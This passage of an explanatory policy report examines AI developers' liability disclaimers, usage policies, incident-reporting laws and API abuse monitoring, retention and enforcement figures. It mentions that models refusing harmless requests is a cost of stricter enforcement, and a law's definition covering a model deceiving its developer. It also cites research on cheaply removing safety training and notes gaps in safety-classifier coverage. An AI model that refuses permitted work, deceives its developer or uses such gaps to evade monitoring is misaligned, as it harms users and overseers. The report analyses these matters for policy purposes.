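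The surveyors also argued that accepting responsibility would make valuations more expensive. The building society had begun to offer buyers a report for which the valuer did accept responsibility. It involved no extra work, but cost £100 more than the ordinary valuation on a £20,000 house and £200 more on a £200,000 one. Lord Templeman estimated that such charges would bring in about £150 million a year across a million sales, and he was plainly unimpressed. A developer that charged extra to accept responsibility for monitoring it already did could expect a similar reaction.

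The Lords confined their decision to ordinary homes, and courts have since upheld disclaimers to people outside a contract. In *McCullagh v Lane Fox Partners Ltd*, reported in Estates Gazette, a buyer's loss from an estate agent's misstatement was also financial. The Court of Appeal held that the agent owed him no duty over the misstatement because he knew that the agent was not accepting responsibility for it.

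American law varies by state, but it places a comparable limit on product disclaimers. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability, a seller's disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone.

### The auditors' paragraph

For more than twenty years, British auditors have used disclaimers in a public document, the audit report, to try to limit their duties to strangers. They began after *Royal Bank of Scotland plc v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, a 2002 Scottish judgment. According to *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports*, guidance from the accountancy body ACCA, the bank had lent to a company that collapsed in 1998 owing it about £13 million. The bank alleged that fraud had distorted the company's accounts and that the auditors had carelessly missed it. The auditors knew that the loan agreement required the company to send its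 audited accounts to the bank.

The auditors argued that they had never expressly assumed responsibility to the bank. The judge held that this wasn't necessary, because they knew who would use the accounts and for what. He added that they could have disclaimed responsibility once they learned about the loan agreement. An appeal failed in 2005.

The large accounting firm PwC responded by adding a disclaimer to its standard audit reports. In January 2003 another professional body, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), recommended one to all its members. The current version, in ICAEW's *The Audit Report and Auditors' Duty of Care to Third Parties* (2018), goes immediately above the auditor's signature under the heading "Use of our report". In it, the auditors state that they have written the report solely for the company's members as a body, and give its purpose.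 They also say that they "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and those members.

The disclaimer paragraph does not change the auditor's duties to the client. ICAEW suggests that auditors tell clients that lenders and others who want to rely on the work can ask the auditors for a separate agreement. It also warns that an auditor's later conduct can override the disclaimer. If auditors learn that a particular bank is likely to rely on their report, ICAEW expects them normally to send that bank a letter disclaiming responsibility.

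English courts have since tested both the wording and that warning. In a 2015 case, a judge relied on the disclaimer to end Barclays Bank's claim against Grant Thornton before trial. The claim concerned audit reports that the bank had received but not commissioned. CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report* explains that the judge regarded the two as sophisticated commercial parties and found that the bank must have expected such a clause. In 2023 a disclaimer in almost the same words failed to end a claim by the buyers of a company against the accountants EAGK. Addleshaw Goddard's *Disclaimers* attributes the difference to the accountants' continuing, direct commercial relationship with the buyers. In this preliminary ruling, the court decided only that the buyers had a realistic prospect of success.

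ACCA doesn't encourage its members to use standard disclaimers. It argues that they devalue the audit report and won't help auditors win back confidence after high-profile failures. It thinks auditors can best limit their liability by doing the audit properly and using disclaimers only in specific cases. The criticism has some force for AI developers too, because readers may reasonably wonder what a developer's monitoring is for if one page advertises it and another says that nobody may rely on it.

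A developer could usefully copy the auditors by saying whom the work is for, putting the limit next to the claim, and writing separately to anyone it knows is relying on it. But the auditors' disclaimer deals with financial losses, and mostly with lenders and investors who have lawyers. In the UK, the same words could not protect a developer from liability if it owed a child a duty of care and injured her through negligence.

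### What a developer can exclude under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives legal effect to some public statements even if nobody signs them. Its heaviest duties fall on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants. The provider is usually the company that put the system on the market, but under Article 25, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then give the employer information, technical access and other help.

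The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This works even against an employer who never agreed to it. But the exception concerns cooperation and documents under the AI Act, so it is no defence to a negligence claim. The developer's marketing also needs to be consistent with the specification, since under the Act a system's intended purpose depends partly on sales material. And because Article 25 is about systems, it doesn't remove the separate duty of general-purpose model developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, though some open-source models are exempt from that duty.

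The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, including toys, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendments also narrowed what counts as a safety component, so a talking toy will not automatically be high-risk.

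The same amendments added a ban that a developer cannot avoid by stating a purpose. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by putting on the market a system intended to generate such material. Cooley explains that the ban can also apply without that intent, if the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A usage policy forbidding such material is not enough, because the safeguards must include ways to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

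A developer can also exclude the EU market. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer does so clearly and unequivocally but an integrator still puts a product containing the model on sale there, the Commission will treat the integrator as the model's provider. Without such an exclusion, the developer keeps a provider's duties. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, but they do not bind the courts.

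The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The company's duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

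Few modifiers will come near that figure. Williams and her co-authors report that in one analysis, fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. They also cite research in which people cheaply undid a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards and remain far below the Commission's indicator. A developer that disclaims responsibility for a modified model cannot assume that the AI Act will always make the modifier responsible instead.

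### Defective products after 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and claimants will sue under those national laws. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless or owed a duty of care.

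The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and it also covers components. If a toy maker builds a model into a toy and a defect in the model makes the toy defective, an injured child can claim against both the toy maker and the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the toy's design or the toy maker's instructions. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

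Damage includes death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so some children could have a claim even if a toy did not injure them physically. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, but they can agree between themselves how to share the cost. Courts consider warnings when they assess what safety people could expect, but according to the directive's recitals, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. Stating "We do not monitor conversations from toys" might lower a parent's expectations of the developer, but it wouldn't make a toy that encourages self-harm safe.

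The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a toy maker later builds that software into a product, the toy maker is liable for its defects and the volunteer who wrote it is not. It is less clear how this applies to a company that gives a model away and earns money from services around it, since a free download may still count as commercial supply.

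### Duties to watch and report

Developers of the most capable models also have duties to public authorities, which a statement to the public cannot remove.

| Law | Which developers | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Under the code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
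| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in the form that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025 | Large developers of the most capable models, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

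The AI Act's duty to track, document and report serious incidents applies whether or not a developer signs the voluntary code of practice. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Cooley notes that the AI Office's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

The code also commits developers to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, offering channels for reporting incidents, watching public forums and code repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Several of these do not require access to anyone's traffic. For example, a developer that cannot read conversations passing through a cloud host can still give the host's customers a way to report a death. The statement "We do not monitor use through cloud hosts" may accurately describe the developer's classifiers, but it would not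 excuse a developer with these duties from following up such a report.

California's law is narrower. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and certain deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters or the developer loses control of the model. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. One child's death after conversations with a toy would normally fall outside the law. In the EU, the developer might have to report the death if its model was classed as having systemic risk and was involved.

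California's deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that looks for incidents less will have fewer to report. But the largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer covered by the law could face that penalty if it says it monitors all use of its models for help with biological weapons but checks only its own API, even if nobody has relied on the statement.

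## Usage policies: what the rules promise and what they leave open

A parent who wanted to know whether anyone was monitoring a talking toy would probably start with the AI developer's usage policy. That policy is mostly about what customers may not do, and a parent could easily read too much into the few sentences about what the developer does.

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their policies in November 2026. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular features, date from 13 November, and its *Usage policies* (2026) from 20 November. The clauses relevant to monitoring are prohibitions, duties passed to the integrator, claims that the developer monitors, and denials that it has to monitor.

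| Type of clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | What an outsider can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Nobody may use Claude to promote or facilitate suicide | Nobody may use OpenAI's services to promote or facilitate suicide | A customer that does this breaks the rules |
| Duty passed to the integrator | A qualified person must review medical advice before it reaches a patient | A licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence | Somebody at the integrator should be checking |
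| Claim to monitor | The Safeguards Team monitors use to enforce the policy | "We monitor and enforce policies" | The developer checks something |
| Denial | None in the usage policy | OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review apps inside ChatGPT | Nobody can count on a review of those apps |

### What developers ask of their customers

A prohibition does not commit the developer to look for breaches. Anthropic's firmest promise is that it "will report" child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects any, but it says only that it "may" suspend the customer responsible. OpenAI reports such material too. Both promises apply only to material that has been found. Similarly, American law requires an online service to report such material if it knows about it, but doesn't require it to search.

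The duties passed to integrators are more demanding. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a model's recommendation can seriously affect someone. A qualified reviewer with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before the integrator gives it to the person affected as advice or uses it to make a decision about them. The integrator must also tell that person that AI was involved. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to consumer-facing uses. The current policy also covers an employer that uses Claude to screen job applicants, who may never see what the model wrote about them.

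OpenAI likewise forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in fields such as medicine, education and housing without human review. When a feature acts on a user's behalf, for example by making purchases, OpenAI makes the user responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". OpenAI's older contract for business customers, the *Business Terms*, made the customer responsible for everything its end users did and for deciding whether the model's outputs were suitable. The customer also agreed to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party made a claim over the customer's product.

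Giving these jobs to the integrator makes sense because a clinic, for example, knows its patients and already employs people who can judge medical advice. But if the clinic skips the review, its patients are unprotected unless somebody else notices.

### What developers say they do themselves

Anthropic's usage policy does not specify which ways of accessing Claude the company monitors. But the company says in its *Transparency Hub*, where it publishes enforcement figures, that it compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images "on our first-party services". That phrase seems to exclude Claude accessed through another company's cloud. A similar phrase in the usage policy would tell readers much more about the rest of Anthropic's monitoring.

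The same page records about 35,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2025, and about 1,000 successful ones. Anthropic evidently enforces its rules on a large scale. But these totals don't separate people banned from the Claude app from companies banned from the API.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the company's methods in more detail. OpenAI uses classifiers, other AI models, blocklists and fingerprint matching to find possible breaches, and staff may review what these flag. It also aims to review reports from outsiders as quickly as possible. These methods cover "activity on our services", but OpenAI does not explain whether that includes activity in a tutoring app built on its API. Under the older OpenAI contract, the API was one of the company's services, but a product that a customer built with it was a "Customer Application". On that reading,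 OpenAI monitors the requests that the tutoring app sends but not the app itself. It could catch a sexual message to a pupil but miss a false advertisement that qualified teachers check the app's lessons.

The plainest limits are in OpenAI's service terms, under which OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review, refuse or remove third-party apps that connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI adds that it has neither developed nor verified these apps, and tells users in capital letters not to enable one unless they know and trust it. It makes a similar disclaimer about GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. OpenAI states that "GPT" in a product's title doesn't imply that it created, supports or endorses the product.

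These denials are useful to anyone who reads them, but few people will. "We monitor and enforce policies" is near the top of the usage policy, while the denial about apps is in the seventh section of a separate document. That denial covers only apps inside ChatGPT, and a toy maker that builds on the API will find no equivalent sentence in that document about whether OpenAI reviews its toy.

### A therapy chatbot without a therapist

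Suppose a start-up sells a therapy chatbot built on one of these developers' models. Users describe how they feel, and the chatbot tells them they probably have depression and recommends a treatment, without any clinician seeing the conversations.

This breaks Anthropic's rules. Their medical category includes "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition", so a qualified person would have to review the diagnosis before the user saw it. Hardly any live chatbot could work that way. The start-up could not avoid the requirement by calling its product a wellness coach. Anthropic exempts wellness content such as education about sleep and stress, which would cover a chatbot that explains how stress affects sleep but not one that diagnoses people.

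OpenAI has a looser rule. A tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence must have "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". That could mean the professional approves every reply, or helps design the chatbot and is available in an emergency. The start-up has no licensed professional, so it fails either version if its advice requires a licence. OpenAI also states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

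The rules are reasonably clear, but it is much less clear who would notice that the start-up was breaking them. It breaks them because nobody reviews the model's replies, and the text that reaches the developer may not show this. A clinic whose psychologists approve every reply could send the model exactly the same requests. If the developer can see when messages arrive, it might infer from a rapid exchange that nobody had time to review the replies. Neither developer says it looks for this.

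Anthropic says it monitors compliance with its whole policy, including the human-review rule. A literal reader could fairly believe that its staff look for cases where no clinician reviews the model's output. But Anthropic doesn't describe any method for finding such cases, and a start-up's investors or patients would be unwise to assume that it has one.

The chatbot's users have the best evidence, since they received a diagnosis and saw no clinician involved. But they may not know whom to tell, because Anthropic does not require the start-up to name Anthropic or Claude. Anthropic publishes an email address for reports of harmful outputs, and OpenAI invites reports of misuse, but users would have to guess which company to contact. Anthropic's policy also binds end users, so they can break its rules without ever having heard of the company.

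If the start-up had published its chatbot as a GPT inside ChatGPT, users would at least know that the model was OpenAI's. They could report the chatbot through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could remove it. Getting help would therefore be easier there, even though that is where OpenAI most explicitly denies endorsing the product.

OpenAI was once more likely to hear about such a chatbot before its users did. According to the change log in OpenAI's usage policies, the company used to run an "App Review" process for products built on its models. In October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval after they submitted an app. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their apps. It said it would instead monitor for violations by "automated and manual methods". A registration form wouldn't have shown whether a clinician reviewed the replies,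 but it would have given OpenAI a reason to ask. Today a gateway needs OpenAI's approval, but a company can build a model into its own product without it.

The start-up has promised to provide a therapist, and the developer has promised in general terms to monitor use, but nobody in this chain has specifically promised to notice that the therapist is missing.

### Whether the rules can be enforced

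A developer can enforce its policy most easily by closing the customer's account, which does not require going to court. The therapy chatbot's users generally cannot enforce the policy, because they are not parties to the contract between the start-up and the developer, and courts usually let outsiders enforce a contract only if it was meant to benefit them. A user could sue for negligence and try to use the developer's rule as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but would face all the difficulties of such a claim.

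*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, by the researcher Kevin Klyman, surveyed 30 developers' policies in April 2024. Klyman noted that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the restrictions in "Responsible AI Licenses", which some developers attach to their models, and that few people would be paid to try enforcing them. Eight of the 30 policies restricted uses such as legal, medical and financial advice, but Klyman warned that a company in a restricted industry could negotiate a private contract with more permissive terms. The published policy would then not show the rules that the customer followed. OpenAI now acknowledges in its public policy that it may grant exceptions to particular partners, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own that it may tailor its restrictions for some government customers.

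Stricter enforcement would also have drawbacks. Klyman pointed out that it might threaten users' privacy by requiring developers to watch them closely, or make models refuse more harmless requests. Both would be serious problems for a therapy service, whose users discuss things they may have told nobody else. A rule can also work without much monitoring, because most companies are not trying to do harm and many will follow a clear policy. A start-up that reads Anthropic's rule before it designs its product may well hire a clinician, though nobody knows how many do.

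Klyman explained that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the AI Office and to integrators, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services go further and require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, for example by warning them, limiting what they can do or suspending the service. Klyman also found that the policies of the Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content that subverts state power or damages the state's honour, so even effective monitoring protects the public only to the extent that the rules it enforces do.

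### What developers disclose about enforcement

Klyman reports that in 2023 all ten leading developers in an earlier study disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those prohibitions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they published 100 kinds of information about their main models. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. All the companies had a chance to respond.

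Five of the index's 100 items concern usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces its rules, how often it does so, and how the rules differ between regions. The average score on these five was 69%, compared with 40.69% for the whole index. All thirteen companies earned the points for stating who may use their models and for what, but they earned only 19 of the 39 points available on the other three items.

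| Company | Score on the five usage-policy items | Points for enforcement methods, enforcement figures and regional differences (out of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 100% | 3 |
| Google | 80% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 60% | 1 |
| xAI | 60% | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 60% | 1 |
| Meta | 40% | 0 |

The scores measure what companies disclose, not how well they monitor. A company could publish a full account of weak enforcement and score well, and Meta may enforce its rules more than its score suggests. Anthropic earned every point without saying whether it monitors all the uses its policy covers, so a parent could not tell from even a perfect score whether the company was monitoring a particular toy.

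Wan and colleagues also found that some disclosures had become less detailed. For the 2024 index, OpenAI had pointed to a document about GPT-4 in which it described human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings and bans, and stated that "we investigate anomalies in API traffic". The equivalent document for o3, which the researchers assessed in 2025, had little on enforcement beyond the model's ability to refuse to generate some images. OpenAI's 2026 page on content moderation restores much of the detail about methods, but not the reference to API traffic, which an integrator would most want to know about.

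More recent evidence suggests that disclosure is still uneven. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 developers in 2026, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It judged that the leading companies had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations, and that the others had made only limited progress. It concluded that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

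A developer can earn a point in the transparency index by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it. Usage policies mostly lack this kind of candour. IBM and Writer, which sell AI mainly to businesses, both disclosed that they lacked information from their customers about how much those customers used their models and for what. IBM still ranked first in the index, and Writer second.

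## What monitoring over an API covers

In its usage policy, OpenAI says little about monitoring except that it happens. It explains much more in its documentation for programmers, which is public, but few parents would think to read it.

### From a request to a ban

Suppose a toy maker with an ordinary OpenAI account sends children's conversations to OpenAI's API as text. Each request carries a key that identifies the account, and software scores the text for risk. OpenAI has sorted requests by risk level since it introduced GPT-5, according to *Safety checks*, a guide for its API customers.

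If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the request fails them, the user receives nothing. This is the only stage that can keep a particular answer from a child, because every later stage comes after the toy has said it.

By default, OpenAI also generates "abuse monitoring logs" for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs can contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the classifiers' results. A few services work differently. For example, OpenAI keeps no such log for its speech-to-text service, so a toy maker that used it would leave no recording of the child's voice in the logs. The child's words would still be logged once the toy maker sent them to one of OpenAI's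 language models.

People then review some of what the software flags. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, authorised employees may read flagged content and confirm or correct the software's judgement. If suspicious activity continues in a customer's project, Google may also refer the whole project for manual review. An older page, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes reviewers auditing the classifiers themselves. A developer needs some auditing of this kind to find harmful conversations that its software misses.

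Finally, the developer decides how to respond. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to the model. Google may email the customer to ask about the activity, limit or suspend the customer's access, or as a last resort close the customer's access to the Gemini API and other Google services. Customers can appeal against a suspension or closure.

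OpenAI added these checks to stop people obtaining hazardous information, and according to the guide, it currently restricts individual users over risky biology or chemistry. A week's grace might alarm a parent if a toy is talking about massacres. OpenAI may well act faster on child safety, but the guide doesn't give a timetable for that.

### Four ways in which "we monitor" can vary

Two developers can both truthfully say "we monitor" while doing very different things. Their monitoring can differ in four dimensions:

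- **Coverage** is the share of traffic that the developer checks. It might check only its own app, or every request to the model by any route.
- **Harms** are the things it looks for, which might be help with biological weapons alone or every breach of its usage policy.
- **Review** is whether a person reads what the software flags, and whether that person works for the developer or the customer.
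- **Response** is what follows, from an entry in a log to a block, a ban or a report to the authorities.

A developer can do well in one dimension and badly in another. For example, it could scan every request but look only for cyberattacks, or it could look for every kind of misuse but see only a tenth of its traffic.

Coverage can have gaps even inside the developer's own operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where people outside the company give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. An outsider who knew about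 the classifiers would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

The choice of which harms to monitor matters just as much for the toy. OpenAI can send API customers safety alerts in four categories: unintended data transfers, unintended access to data, unintended destructive activity and "other". The first three suit AI agents that work with a company's files. If the toy told a gruesome bedtime story, an alert would have to go under "other", and the story might not trigger an alert at all.

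### Election answers through the app and the API

A company's safeguards may also differ between its own app and its API. In November 2026 Anthropic told the American broadcaster NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive when testers put election questions to Claude through the API. The testers reported comparable results on the web, so the choice of interface may have made little difference.

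If Anthropic's explanation were correct, it would be more worrying, because other companies build their products on the developer interface. Those products could lack safeguards such as web search. When Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the midterm elections, its Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. But a company that builds a product on the interface normally decides whether the model can search the web. A voter using a local newspaper's election chatbot might therefore get an answer from a model that could not look anything up.

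The same argument arose over an election test in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had questioned leading models through their APIs. A spokesperson for Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use. Proof News acknowledged that chatbots might answer differently, but expected voters to often encounter the API versions, without knowing it, in other companies' apps and websites. Proof News had the stronger argument, because a safeguard that exists only in the developer's own app doesn't protect those voters.

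These safeguards are guardrails rather than monitoring, but developers face the same problem when they describe what they monitor. "We monitor Claude" or "we monitor ChatGPT" could refer to a model or to an app, and most readers will not know there is a difference.

### What the developer learns about a product's users

A developer knows which customer account sent a request, but may not be able to tell that customer's users apart. OpenAI therefore recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each end user. The customer creates the code by hashing the user's email address or internal user number, a transformation that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell whether ten alarming requests came from one person or ten, without learning who sent them.

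Identifiers also make enforcement more precise. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier without affecting the customer's other users. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistake could be serious for that user. Customers also don't have to send identifiers. If a toy maker doesn't, OpenAI may see thousands of children as one account, and would have to either tolerate a problem or cut off every toy.

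Even with an identifier, OpenAI would not learn that the user was three years old. The identifier might refer to the parent's account in the toy maker's app or to the toy itself, and it would stay the same when a friend played with the toy.

The developer also sees little of a product's design through the API. A toy maker might run its own filter on each answer before the toy reads it aloud, so the developer's logs could contain a graphic story that no child heard. Or the toy might use models from two companies, each of which would receive only part of the conversation. The developer cannot tell from the traffic whether the toy has a button for reporting problems, or whether anyone at the toy maker reads the reports.

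The traffic also does not include the box, the advertisement or the shop's age recommendation. Google emails some customers to understand their use, which could reveal these facts if they reply honestly. But it does this only after a customer's use already appears to break the rules.

### Zero data retention and Private Safety Processing

Many businesses do not want an AI developer to keep their data for a month. OpenAI lets approved API customers keep their content out of its abuse logs through either "Modified Abuse Monitoring" or zero data retention. Zero data retention also stops some API features from storing conversations. In return, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content.

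Under zero data retention, OpenAI's software can still check a request while processing it and refuse to answer. The company also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, and if it detects a possible case in an image, it keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. But without stored conversations, the software has had to check each interaction separately.

OpenAI announced a way around that limit on 19 August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and asks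 in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may suggest a planned attack.

Under the zero-retention version, the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyse them there or in transit, and when they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide on enforcement, but its staff see the content only if the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI now lists the option in its regular API documentation, with the technical requirements customers must meet to use it.

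The new system improves the software's coverage because it can find patterns that no single request reveals. It also leaves human review to the customer. That is sensible for a bank, which has trained security staff and a strong interest in catching a criminal who has stolen an employee's password. It works less well when the customer's own product is the problem. If a toy maker's careless instructions caused the toy to tell violent stories, only the people who wrote those instructions would be entitled to read the flagged conversations. OpenAI could still end the toy maker's access, but without reading what the toy had said.

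OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep flagged content and have staff read it. It notifies the customer in writing, but the public has no way to find out, so someone who had read all of OpenAI's documentation still could not tell which arrangement applied to a particular toy.

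### How Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic initially took the opposite approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Anthropic's rule that business customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* dates the rule to 9 June 2026 and gives much the same reason as OpenAI, that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when software flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access.

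The rule covers only Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. A toy maker has little need for models this capable, so it could probably choose a cheaper Claude model and, if eligible, still have zero data retention.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 businesses, many in regulated industries. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends its findings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

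While customers wait for that system, some can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that zero retention affects only stored data, and that the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic". That sentence is unusually specific about coverage, and it would help the public more in the usage policy than on a support page for business customers.

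Google sells Gemini through the Gemini API and through its cloud business, under different terms.

| Arrangement | What the company or customer keeps | Who may read flagged content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts and responses, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Conversations, in the customer's own storage | The customer; OpenAI's staff only if the customer shares it, except for images flagged as possible child abuse |
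| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Prompts and outputs, normally 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Activity data, in the customer's own cloud account if it chooses | The customer, if it opts for fully automated review by Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs, 55 days | Authorised Google employees |
| Google's cloud service, ordinary Gemini models | Prompts that software finds suspicious, up to 90 days; none by default for customers with a master agreement | Authorised Google employees |
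| Google's cloud service, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Google has no right to human review for customers with a master agreement |

A developer can do much less about a complaint once these periods have ended. Suppose a parent learns in January what a toy said in early November. If the toy used OpenAI's API and the software flagged nothing at the time, OpenAI would normally have deleted the conversation by then. If it used the Gemini API, Google would also have deleted the conversation from its logs, though a few weeks later than OpenAI. The toy maker might still have a copy. If a developer promises to investigate complaints, it would help people to know the deadline.

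### What enforcement figures leave out

Two editions of Anthropic's transparency page give its enforcement totals for 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Items reported to NCMEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 |
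| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The increase might reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts, and the total alone can't show which. Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries it does not serve and accounts that break its terms in other ways, so the total is not a count of harmful acts.

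Anthropic's reports to NCMEC rose about eightfold during 2025, but some of the increase may come from better detection. In the first half of the year, Anthropic described matching uploads against known images. In the second half, it also used classifiers, which can recognise material that nobody has catalogued.

About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in each half of 2025. Most banned users did not appeal, with about one appeal for every 28 bans in the second half of the year, so this rate can't be used to infer what share of all bans were correct. Appeals also provide no information about harmful accounts that Anthropic never noticed.

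To judge the monitoring, an outsider would need to know how much traffic the developer checked, how many flags were wrong and how much harm the monitoring missed. The developer can only estimate the missed harm, by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations where it has permission. Neither OpenAI's page on content moderation nor Google's page on the Gemini API gives even the total number of bans.

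### A numerical example

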